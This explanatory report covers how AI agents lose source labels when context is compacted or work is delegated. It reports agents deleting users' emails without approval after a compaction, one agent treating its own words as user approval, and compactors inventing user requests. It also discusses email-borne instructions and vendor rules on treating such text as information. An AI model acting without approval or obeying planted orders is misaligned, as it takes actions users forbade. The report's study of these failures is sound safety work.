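# Loss of source labels when AI agents summarize, compress context or delegate to subagents

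## What is a source label, and where does an agent keep it?

An AI agent is a language model that calls a tool (a program such as a search engine, a mail reader or a database client), reads the result, chooses the next call, and repeats this until it finishes the task. Some agents run for hours and collect far more text than a model can read at once. The software around the model then replaces the older part of the record with a summary, or the agent gives part of the work to another agent and gets back a report. In both cases a model rewrites what the agent has found, and it often keeps a claim but drops the record of where the claim came from. Even without an attacker, a rumour, a database reading and the model's own guess can end up as sentences of the same form.

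A source label is any information that lets a reader work out where a claim came from, such as the type of message it appeared in, its author, the document, the tool call, the date, or the exit status (a code that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed). Provenance is a broader term for the full record of a claim's origin and the steps that changed it.

### The message list

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), written by the engineers behind the coding agent Pi, describes the agent's loop. The program that runs the agent sends the model a list of messages. The first request holds a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole session), definitions of the available tools, and the user's message. The model answers with a message that contains a tool call. The program executes the call, adds the result to the list, and sends the entire list again, so the list grows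 at each step.

Each message has a role. System messages carry standing instructions, user messages the user's requests, assistant messages the model's own output, and tool messages the results of tool calls. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the role "specifies the source of each message". There, OpenAI reserves system messages for itself and gives companies that build on its models a separate developer role. The application, not the model, always sets the role, so the model cannot garble this label, at least while the message remains in the message list.

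The role is a coarse label, though. Under OpenAI's definitions, the user role covers what end users type and is also "a catch-all" for other data given to the model. Developers may also insert assistant messages that no model wrote. An email that someone pastes into the chat has the same role as that person's own words. The rest of the label is stored elsewhere. The tool's name and the exact query are in the assistant message that made the call, just before the result. An email's sender and date are in its header, inside the text of the tool result. Words such as "perhaps" mark doubt. The order of the messages also works as a label, because under OpenAI's rules a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank.

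A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the provider rejects the request when the list of messages outgrows it. The user can then start an empty conversation, which loses past decisions and unfinished work, or the program can compact the old one by replacing older parts of the history with a shorter text. Earendil reports that in practice implementations ask a model for a summary, though a fixed rule could in principle choose what to keep. Afterwards the list holds the system prompt, the tools, the summary and the most recent turns. The summary is a single block of text that replaces dozens of messages, each of which had its own role.

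Delegation has a similar effect. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task and starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of it. Each subagent reads its sources in its own message list, and the orchestrator usually gets the subagent's report without those messages.

### Four items about one supplier

In a fictitious example, an agent is reviewing a company's payments to its suppliers. After an hour, its message list includes an unsigned email alleging fake invoices, the result of a ledger query, an instruction from the user, and a guess the agent wrote down while working.

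| Item | Origin | Standing | Evidential status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The September invoices are fake" | Unknown sender, through the mail tool | Information only; the agent may look into it | Unchecked allegation, dated 2 October |
| Two September invoices have no purchase order | The company ledger, through a query the agent ran | Information only; a basis for a factual finding | Direct reading; the query succeeded on 5 October |
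| "Do not contact the supplier" | The user, in the chat | Binding until the user changes it | An instruction, so neither true nor false; dated 5 October |
| "Perhaps nobody delivered the goods" | The agent itself | None; a lead to follow up | Guess, hedged with "perhaps" |

The columns separate three things that a source label can convey. Origin is who or what made a statement. Standing is what the agent may do based on that statement. Evidential status is how far anyone has checked the statement, how firmly its author stated it, and when.

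A source's authority to instruct the agent is separate from its reliability as evidence. The email and the ledger result both arrive as tool messages, and neither may give the agent orders, but the email is a rumour and the ledger result is a company record. A model that knew only their role would have no reason to weigh them differently. If the user had written "I think those invoices are fake", the remark would come from the person with the most authority in the conversation, but it would still be an unchecked claim.

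Of the three, origin seems the most valuable to keep, because a reader who knows it can often infer the other two. Someone who knows that a sentence came from an anonymous email doesn't need to be told that it binds nobody and that nobody has checked it. This inference can fail, since a ledger query that timed out halfway has the same origin as one that succeeded. But a reader can infer almost nothing about origin from the other two, since "unchecked" describes the email and the agent's guess equally well.

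### Omission, label loss and invention

Suppose the agent's history grows too long, and a model compresses the four items into one line: "invoices are fake; supplier under review". This summary fails in three ways.

The first is omission, where the claim is gone, as with the ledger reading and the user's instruction not to contact the supplier. Truncation also causes omissions. OpenAI explained in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation grew too long for the model, the system cut it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user might not know which parts the model could still see.

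"Invoices are fake" is a case of label loss. It keeps the content of the allegation but leaves out the unknown sender, the date and the fact that it was an allegation. A claim that has lost its source in this way is a washed claim. The next reader, very possibly the same agent an hour later, could mistake it for a finding from the ledger, where an agent reviewing payments would normally find such information.

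The summary adds the claim "supplier under review". The agent was reviewing payments, and nothing in the four items shows that anyone had opened a review of the supplier, which in most companies is a formal step with consequences.

Each of these errors takes a different check to find. One finds omissions by looking for each original claim in the summary, and inventions by looking for each summary claim in the originals. Both checks miss label loss because the claim appears in both texts. To find it, one has to pair the two versions of the claim and compare their source labels. A test that checks only whether the facts survived will count a claim that has lost its label as a success.

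These categories can overlap. "The ledger shows that the invoices are fake" loses the true source and invents a false one. "The invoices may be fake" keeps the doubt but loses the sender. Ordinary prose stores labels as words in the same sentence as the claim, so a writer who shortens the sentence has to decide whether to keep the label.

### Provenance in databases and on the web

Database researchers studied a version of this problem before AI agents existed. A query can combine many tables, and a person who sees a surprising value in the answer wants to know what produced it. *Why and Where* (Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the set of stored records that explain why a row is in the answer. Where-provenance is the place the query copied a particular value from. For example, suppose a query lists the names of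 all suppliers with an invoice above $4,000. The where-provenance of each name is a cell in the supplier table. The why-provenance includes both the supplier's record and the large invoice, although no part of that invoice appears in the answer.

The split also applies fairly well to summaries. The words "invoices are fake" come from the email, which answers "where". The ledger reading, with its missing purchase orders, belongs under "why" because it may have led the model to drop "alleged". However, a database can compute both kinds of provenance because the query is a formal expression whose steps anyone can retrace. A model that writes a summary leaves no such expression, so software has to record the links at the time of writing or guess at them later.

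In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance records. Its three core types are entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as documents or data files, and activities are processes that use entities and generate new ones. Agents are the people, organisations or software responsible for activities, so the term covers much more than AI agents. In these terms, the email, the ledger result, the instruction and the guess are entities. Compaction is an activity that used all four and generated a fifth, the summary, and the model that wrote it is an agent acting for the company.

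A PROV record that treats the whole summary as one entity would be accurate but not much help, because it would link the summary to four messages without showing which of them the claim "invoices are fake" came from. To be useful here, the record has to treat each claim as an entity with its own links, for instance by using typed labels, which are data fields separate from the wording.

### Whose words count

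The companies that train the models have based their rules of conduct on source labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model needs a way to decide which instructions apply, because they come from OpenAI, developers and users and can conflict. OpenAI calls its method the chain of command.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks authority from highest to lowest: root (rules in the document that nobody can override), system, developer, user, guideline (defaults that context can override), and no authority. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority. To decide what to follow, the model collects every candidate instruction and gives each one the level of the message or rule section that contains it. It then sets aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher level or that a later message at the same level replaces. The agent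 must follow "Do not contact the supplier" because it appears in a user message. If the same sentence had appeared in the anonymous email, the agent should have treated it as information about the email, not as an instruction.

Tool results can gain some authority, so the message role alone no longer shows how much an agent should trust them. A user who asks for a new software feature normally wants the agent to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 describe this as implicit authority, which applies when it matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. On OpenAI's scale, an instruction file in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. All three arrive as tool messages, so the agent can distinguish them only by file path or web address.

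Under OpenAI's rule, an agent that is unsure where an instruction came from should ask the user before taking any action that could cause harm or loss. This is sensible, but it works only if the agent can notice that the source is missing, and a claim that has lost its source label looks like any other sentence.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog includes an updated chain of command and a new section on the use of context. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". One new example applies the concern with origin to facts as well as instructions. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai. The user has never told the model about an allergy, but an old order confirmation in the available emails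 mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to say where it saw this and ask whether to add a note to the order. It considers both ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking to be bad answers. thezvi agrees with the principle. If a summary reduced the email to "user has a peanut allergy", the model would still have the fact but could not tell that this rule applied.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case similar to the supplier example. A model has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if there is a problem with the bank details. The user gave this permission with limits, and a summary that kept only "payments approved" would lose them.

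For the Claude models, the corresponding document is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (PDF edition dated January 2026). Three parties can instruct Claude: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on the model) and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which implies that a source label written in words is itself only a claim.

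Both companies extend these rules to delegated work. In Anthropic's scheme, the orchestrator acts as operator or user towards its subagents and treats whatever they send back as conversational input. OpenAI requires an agent that delegates to keep its subagents within the same limits, so it must pass the ban on contacting the supplier to each of them as a ban. These rules state what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models may also fall short of the October 2026 text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

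Compaction can change an instruction's authority under rules of this kind. Under OpenAI's 2025 procedure, an instruction takes the authority level of the message that contains it. If the summary of the supplier review had kept the user's ban, the ban's level would depend on the role that the application's programmers had chosen for the summary message. If they file summaries as assistant messages, the ban has no authority under a literal reading of the procedure. If they file them as user messages, the ban keeps its authority, but any order that the model copied unquoted from the anonymous email has the same authority.

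## What happens to source labels when an agent's context is compacted?

Most source labels disappear when the compacting model writes its summary. The program then deletes the older messages, so the agent can no longer check the summary against them.

### One compaction, step by step

If t counts the compactions in a session, each one fits the same formula:

Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

C is the compactor, meaning the model and prompt that write the summary. P is the fixed part of every request, such as the system prompt and tool definitions. Mₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, which is empty at the first compaction. Hₜ contains the older messages that the program is about to delete, and Rₜ contains the recent messages that it keeps word for word. Mₜ is the new summary, and the agent continues from P, Mₜ and Rₜ.

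Compaction takes the history Hₜ as input, but the agent then continues without it. The second compaction therefore has access to the first stretch of history only through M₁, the first summary. If M₁ contains "invoices are fake" without mentioning the email that the claim came from, the second compactor can't see that email.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as starting when the history's length in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) reaches a chosen fraction of the model's limit. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, compacts at half the window by default, according to Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent starts at about 80%, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses 90% in its testing software. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Compaction*, gives a fixed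 default of 150,000 tokens. With a lower threshold, each compaction covers a shorter stretch of history, but the agent rewrites its history more often over a long session.

Not every compactor receives all four inputs. Earendil's agent Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent messages (roughly 5 to 20 turns) as Rₜ and converts everything earlier into running text. It sends this text to a model in a separate request with its own system prompt, so the compactor receives neither Rₜ nor the agent's standing instructions. The request can go to a different model from the one that did the work.

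This conversion already changes the role label. The role is a field that the application sets in the message list, but in running text it can only be a word, for example at the start of a line, as in the transcripts Wang and colleagues format for one of the prompts they test. The compactor can still read the label, but an email containing a line that starts with "user" would now look much like a message from the user.

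The compactor then fills in a summary template. Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant) also uses, has headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress (work done, work under way and obstacles), key decisions, next steps and "critical context". It calls for short sections that keep exact file paths, function names and error messages.

In the supplier review, the user's instruction not to contact the supplier belongs under constraints. That heading would also work as a coarse source label, because the prompt defines it as a place for what the user mentioned. The allegation, the ledger reading and the agent's guess have no such heading and would probably all end up under "critical context", which Pi describes as data, examples or references needed to continue. A careful compactor could treat the sender of an email as a reference, but the prompt doesn't require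 it.

Each label meets a slightly different end:

| Label | In the message list | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A field on each message | A word in the summary, if the compactor includes one |
| Link between a result and its query | The same call number on both | Gone, and the query survives only if the compactor copies it |
| Date | An email header or a field in the tool result | Gone unless the compactor copies it |
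| Success or failure | An exit code or an error text | Pi's prompt asks for error messages, but has no place for the fact that a query succeeded |
| Doubt | Words such as "perhaps" | Depends on the new wording |
| Order | Position in the list | Replaced by the order of the headings |

The call number is the most precise of these labels. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex gives a tool call and its output the same identifier, so software can trace an output back to the exact command. Once the program deletes both messages, a copied identifier would match nothing in the agent's context.

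Summaries also have very little room for labels. In tests by Wang and colleagues, they were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced, and their length hardly depended on the input. With Pi's prompt, summaries averaged 533 tokens for agent histories of 10,000 tokens and 631 tokens for histories of 100,000. The longer histories had about 120 turns, which leaves around five tokens per turn. A sender and a date would use up those tokens, leaving none for the claim itself.

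### The role under which a summary returns

The summary goes back into the message list as one entry, so every claim in it takes that entry's role. Companies differ in which role they give the entry.

Anthropic's developer interface returns the summary as a block of the type "compaction". In the documentation's example code, the developer adds this block to the list inside an assistant message, and from then on the interface drops everything before it. The user's instruction, the ledger reading and the anonymous allegation would all then appear as part of the model's own output. The block's type identifies the text as a summary, but this single label covers all of it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer variant, in which the developer decides when to compact and puts the returned block at the start of the list. Developers who write their own summariser insert its output as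 a separate message, so they choose its role.

A program can send its history to OpenAI's compaction endpoint, a web address that returns a shorter version. In the example output that OpenAI publishes, the user's message stays word for word under the user role, followed by an encrypted item that has a type but no role. A forum post, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes earlier documentation under which all user messages stayed verbatim and the encrypted item replaced everything else, including tool calls and their results. In its current guide, OpenAI states only that the new list can include retained items.

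Going by the earlier description, this design would preserve the exact wording and role of an instruction such as "Do not contact the supplier". The email, the ledger result and the agent's guess would go into the encrypted item, which OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Nobody outside the company can open it to check whether the allegation is still labeled as an allegation.

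Bolin reports that in an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary when the user typed a command, and the resulting assistant message became the new input. Codex now calls the compaction endpoint automatically. When it runs on another provider's model, it appears to write a readable summary instead and add it as a user message, after up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages. Because user messages outrank assistant messages, such a summary carries more weight than the agent's own earlier messages, even though a model wrote it.

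Codex puts a short preface before such a summary, telling the model that another language model wrote it. The preface is an accurate source label for the summary, but it doesn't identify the sources of the claims inside.

Hermes has a stronger preface. It marks the summary as reference material, tells the model not to treat it as active instructions, and directs it to respond only to the latest user message. This would stop an agent from obeying an order that came from an email. Read literally, it would also cancel the user's ban on contacting the supplier, which should stay active. According to Nous Research, Hermes always keeps the system prompt and the first exchange, so a ban in the user's opening message would survive in its original form, but a ban from the middle of the session would not have that protection.

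### What the prompts request

None of the readable prompts here contains a general instruction to record where a claim came from. Anthropic's default prompt is a single paragraph that tells the model the summary will replace the history and instructs it to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A learning is more or less by definition a claim without its source. Developers can write their own prompt that requires sources, but a custom prompt completely replaces the default.

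Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a more detailed prompt, although the available descriptions are unofficial. My Weird Prompts' *How Claude Code's Conversation Compaction Actually Works* lists nine sections, including the user's intent as a direct quote and a summary of all user messages. These would keep the user's words separate from the rest, much as Pi's heading for constraints does. The other sections cover technical concepts, files, errors, reasoning and remaining work, but none is for recording where a finding came from. *Claude Code — Compaction Deep Dive*, which examines the code of one published version, also describes a lighter mechanism that clears old tool results without rewriting anything.

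Some products put original material back after the summary. Claude Code reloads up to five recent files, according to the unofficial notes *Auto Compaction*. Codex re-inserts its tool definitions and information about the working environment after an automatic compaction, according to *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code. This material keeps its labels because it comes straight from the program or the disk.

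| Product | Kept or restored word for word | Form of the summary | Request for sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interface at a token threshold | Nothing, unless the developer reinserts recent turns | Readable block in an assistant message | None |
| Claude Code | Up to five recent files | Readable text | A direct quote for the user's intent, nothing for tool results |
| OpenAI's endpoint, which Codex uses | User messages, in OpenAI's example | Encrypted item without a role | Outsiders cannot check |
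| Codex with other providers' models | Recent user messages | Readable text, apparently in a user message | None |
| Pi (OpenClaw uses the same prompt) | About 20,000 tokens of recent messages | Readable text before the recent messages | None, but exact paths and error messages |
| Hermes Agent | System prompt and first exchange | Readable text under a "reference only" notice | Its headings track the state of tasks |

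OpenAI's guide also shows that software can carry some information through compaction without asking a model to rewrite it. After the encrypted item, the interface adds a separate item with the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format. Automatic compaction saves the definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation, keeping them in order through repeated compactions. The guide describes nothing similar for the source of a claim, though it seems fairly easy to do for labels that the program already holds, such as roles and call numbers.

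### Instructions that disappear

The best measurements of what compaction loses concern instructions. Wang and colleagues use the term "side constraint" for a user instruction that governs how an agent carries out a task and still applies on later turns, such as "Do not contact the supplier." Losing a side constraint doesn't change the goal of the task, so the agent keeps working, and nothing looks wrong until it does something forbidden.

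Their first experiment is based on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it reportedly began deleting her emails after a compaction. In the experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was asked to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest what to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox totaled about 157,000 tokens, and the program compacted the history with Pi's prompt once the history passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going." and never approved a deletion.

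The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the constraint and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 compacted histories, each of which Wang and colleagues continued with five different phrases, so the 25 sessions with the constraint correspond to five summaries.

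In one session shown in the paper, the summary left out the constraint and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. In the terms of the supplier example, this is an invention as well as an omission, because the summary contained a request that the user had never made.

When the scripted user repeated the constraint right after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions. In one kind of failure, the agent wrote a statement that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. The instruction was present in these cases, and the agent seems to have confused its own words with the user's.

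### How much CONPACT finds missing

The larger test, CONPACT, places known constraints in long histories and checks whether they survive compaction. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf or always giving measurements in metric units. They added each constraint to 50 ordinary chats, 50 sessions of an agent that uses tools, and 50 long web research histories, which gives 750 cases per type of history for each compactor. A history is usually about 100,000 tokens long, with the constraint in the first user message. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judges whether the compacted text still contains the constraint as an instruction, in any wording. It agreed with a human annotator on all 50 examples that both labelled.

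On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction. Survival ranged from 0% to 98% across the 24 combinations of compactor and source, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Six of the combinations used one of two methods that do not summarise, either keeping the last five turns or deleting individual tokens, and these retained almost nothing. The 18 combinations with a summarising model averaged about 23%.

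The share of constraints that survives compaction depends on both the prompt and the model. With gpt-oss-120b as the compactor, 36% of constraints in the tool-using sessions survived with Pi's prompt and 19% with Anthropic's default prompt. Pi's prompt has a heading for constraints, which probably explains some of the gap, but most constraints were still lost. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a proprietary model, on longer histories of 220,000 tokens. With Pi's prompt, it kept 98% of constraints in the research sessions but only 7% in the chats.

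The chat result deserves some caution because the experimenters made each long chat by joining about 128 shorter conversations on related topics. A compactor might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied. The research histories are a fairer test because, in the standard 100,000-token version, each is a single continuous session. In that version, gpt-oss-120b kept 20% with Pi's prompt and 8% with Anthropic's.

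Retention also depends on the length of the history and the position of the constraint. In the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% with a history of only 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model picks up constraints more easily when they are close to the summarisation request, which comes at the end. If so, compaction is most likely to drop what users said at the start, where they tend to put their ground rules.

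Wang and colleagues also test behaviour, by giving a model the compacted history and a question with two possible answers, one of which breaks the constraint. Since a model can pick the right answer by luck, they correct for guessing:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) / (compliance with the constraint added after the summary − compliance without the constraint)

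For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on the tool-using sessions, this is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. When the model had the complete history, including the constraint, it complied in only 65.1% of cases. A constraint at the start of 100,000 tokens apparently had a weak effect even before compaction, so compaction accounts for only part of the failure.

Constraints inserted into old transcripts are artificial because the agent never knew about them, so Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, using the sessions in which coding agents worked on those reports. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of them, compared with almost none of the artificial ones, because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked.

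That last result shows the limits of what CONPACT measures. In those cases the original instruction was gone, and what survived was presumably the agent's restatement of it in an assistant message. The judge only checks whether the instruction appears in the compacted text. "Supplier not to be contacted" would probably pass without any record of who decided this, although an agent that read it could mistake it for its own earlier preference and drop it when it became inconvenient. CONPACT therefore measures omission and would count label loss as a success, so the 17% should not be read as the share of claims that keep their source.

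### Keeping the constraints outside the summary

A better prompt only partly solves the problem. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking for every lasting user constraint, retention in the chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, another open-weight model.

Their alternative keeps the user's standing instructions in a separate register that the compactor never rewrites. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions meant to last beyond the current task. It also sees the preceding assistant message, to interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the constraints it has already found, to avoid duplicates. For each new constraint, it saves a one-sentence version and the supporting words from the user's message. The program adds the register after the summary at every compaction.

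The register contained 90% of the constraints in the chats, 94% in the tool-using sessions and 95% in the research sessions. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%, close to the model's compliance when the experimenters added the constraint by hand. The extra model used at most about 13 seconds of computing per 100,000 tokens of history.

The register works partly because it uses source labels before compaction can remove them. The small model takes constraints only from messages in the user role, so everything in the register should have come from those messages. An order in the anonymous email would arrive as a tool result, so it would not enter the register unless the user pasted the email into the chat.

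It is unclear how well this would work outside the experiment. In the standard setting, each constraint began with "For the rest of this session", the kind of persistence the small model is meant to detect, and the figures above 90% don't cover the constraints from real bug reports. The procedure as described only adds entries. If the user later allowed the agent to contact the supplier, the old ban would stay in the register, and the agent would have to infer from the later message that it no longer applied. The register also doesn't help with evidence, so an agent using it would retain the ban on contacting the supplier but could still mistake an anonymous allegation for a finding from the ledger.

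## How much of a summary has no source at all?

A register of the user's instructions protects only one part of a summary. The compactor also writes down findings, decisions and plans, and some of them match nothing the agent read. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) tried to measure how many. They divide a summary into entries, each a single bullet point such as a decision, an identifier or a task still to do. They call an entry supported if a tool output or the previous summary establishes its content, and unsupported otherwise.

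### Prompts that ask for plans

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official code or documentation of agent systems and noted what each one explicitly requests. They excluded prompts that circulate only as unofficial copies, such as Claude Code's. Of the 29 prompts, 18 ask for decisions, 17 ask for next steps, and 21 ask for at least one of the two. Codex's prompt asks for "clear next steps", and the prompt for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, asks for the current plan and the immediate next step.

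These requests are reasonable, because an agent that has lost its history needs to know what to do next. But tool outputs rarely contain a next step. The ledger in the supplier review can show that two invoices have no purchase order, but not what the agent should do about them. The compactor has to work that out while writing, so part of every such summary is new reasoning.

By Min and Chen's count, nine of the 18 prompts that request decisions don't request the reasons. Without the reasons, a later reader can't tell whether a decision came from the user, the evidence or the compactor.

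### Counting the entries

To see how much of this reasoning has a source, Min and Chen audited summaries written by one compactor, OpenClaw in its "safeguard" mode. This mode is the default for new configurations and uses a different prompt from the one OpenClaw shares with Pi. The mode requires five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user asks, and exact identifiers.

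The prompt also has a rule about sources, which most prompts in the previous section lack. If several people write to the agent, the compactor must attribute each fact, preference, instruction and decision to the person who sent it, and must leave unattributed statements unattributed. The rule relies on a sender field on user messages, so it doesn't cover emails or other tool results.

The audit used 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps for things like music, payments and notes. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was both agent and compactor and attempted each task three times. These 270 runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries, or about 40 per summary.

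Min and Chen labeled the entries with another model, Jev, which outputs a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. The question was whether an entry contained information from a tool output or the previous summary, rather than only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. They counted an entry as unsupported if the probability was below 0.5.

| Section of the summary | Unsupported | Number of entries |
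|---|---|---|
| Pending user asks | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

The overall figure is as low as 17.9% largely because more than half of all entries are identifiers, which the compactor mostly copies. Among the other entries, Jev found no source for about 35%. Open to-dos and pending user asks make up 15% of all entries but about three-fifths of the unsupported ones.

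Min and Chen describe these shares as upper bounds, and the true figures may be much lower. To check Jev, they sampled 300 entries, half from decisions and half from open to-dos, had language models label them under a written protocol, and settled disagreements themselves. Jev scored a supported entry above an unsupported one about 90% of the time, but at the 0.5 threshold it recognised only 64.2% of the supported entries.

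The published percentages fit a sample of about 245 supported and 53 unsupported entries. With its error rates, Jev would have classed about 136 of these entries as unsupported, or roughly 46%, whereas the annotators classed 18% as unsupported. This reconstruction relies on rounded figures, and the sample has a larger share of entries from failed runs than the full audit. Still, it suggests that the true unsupported share of decisions and to-dos could be less than half of what Jev measured.

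The result also comes from only one compactor, one model and one benchmark. Min and Chen made the program compact its history at only 4,096 tokens so that even short tasks would trigger compaction. Commercial products typically wait until the history is at least 20 times longer, and nobody has shown how the share changes at that length.

### Requests the user never made

A faithful copy of the user's own request normally counts as unsupported, so the 86.1% for pending user asks is not a rate of invented requests. Jev reads the task instruction but doesn't count it as a source, because the agent can still see the instruction after compaction. OpenClaw's software itself puts the user's task at the top of the pending user asks section in every summary, which would account for about half of the 1,384 entries.

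The number of invented requests is unknown, but an invented request does more harm than most other unsupported entries. A heading such as "Pending user asks" is a source label for every line below it, marking each as a request from the user that the agent should carry out. Suppose the compactor in the supplier review adds "open a review of the supplier", which the user never requested. Under open to-dos, the line would be a plan with no stated source, but under pending user asks it would be falsely attributed to the user and carry the user's authority.

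An agent that follows its rules carefully would then be more likely to make the mistake, since it is supposed to do what the user asks. It also has little reason to check with the user, who has already asked, according to the heading. One summary in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues contained such a request.

### New inventions at each compaction

Only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and to-dos were still there in the next summary, and 5.3% three summaries later. Supported entries disappeared at a similar rate. Yet summaries averaged about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, whether they were the first of a session (4.3), the second (3.9) or a later one (3.8). Min and Chen conclude that the compactor writes most of them anew each time, so a single clean-up would not be enough. However, their matching required at least 90% of the characters to agree, so a plan that the compactor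 thoroughly reworded would count as new.

The few invented entries that survive into the next summary count as supported there, because the definition treats the previous summary as a source. For example, a plan that the compactor invented at the first compaction becomes a supported entry at the second. This helps to explain why the unsupported share of all entries fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in third and later ones. The fall does not necessarily mean that the agent's information improved.

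False entries can last much longer in other settings. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent's program replaced the record of its actions with a summary every 100 turns, compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept a separate list of goals. Sometimes both the goals and the summary contained false information about the state of the game. Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it could take a very long time to undo, while the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals.

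Some of the agent's false beliefs came from its training data. In later remakes of the game, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard. The original has no tea, but the agent spent many hours looking for it. So a summary can also contain claims from the compactor's general knowledge, with nothing to distinguish them from what the agent saw on the screen.

Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations. Google lists this critic among the causes of the fixations, which makes sense because a critic that reads only the poisoned context has nothing to compare it with. These observations come from a few long runs in 2025 and include no counts. The writer Drew Breunig has since used "context poisoning" for any error that enters an agent's context and that the agent keeps referring to.

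### From a summary entry to a failed task

Unsupported entries, such as the compactor's guesses about the next step, are usually correct. In the sample of 300, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. An entry counted as correct if following it would not break any of the task's checks.

Unsupported summary entries that are wrong can still cause a run to fail. Min and Chen traced the audit's failed runs back from the failed check to the action responsible, and then to any summary entry that the action carried out. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. They set aside nine because the benchmark's own solution wrongly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. In 29 of the other 35, the agent had carried out a specific summary entry. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted a tool output, and four were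 supported.

In one of the failures, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The titles were in a note, and the friend wanted only some of them. The compactor wrote the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", and the agent then sent every title in the note.

Nothing in the to-do is plainly false, since there was a list and Leslie was expecting a message, but it leaves out the condition and the fact that the condition came from Leslie. The user's instruction was still in the context word for word, so the agent could have noticed "as per their request" and looked up what the friend had asked for. However, the to-do described a complete action that seemed to need no further checking, and the agent had no way of knowing that the compactor had made it up.

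Min and Chen call this pattern a rewritten constraint, and it accounts for 15 of the 29 failures. Five others were invented deliverables. In one, the user only wanted a payment refunded, but the compactor added a to-do to verify and report the transaction, so the agent submitted a transaction number when the task expected no answer. Three failures followed entries that contradicted the evidence, such as a wrong total for the money sent to a roommate. In the remaining six, the agent followed one of its own earlier choices or a partial result that the summary presented as complete.

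An agent can mistake partial results for complete ones even without a summary. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes an AppWorld agent that had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it had read only the first page of results. Compaction makes this error harder to notice, because the summary no longer shows that there was a second page.

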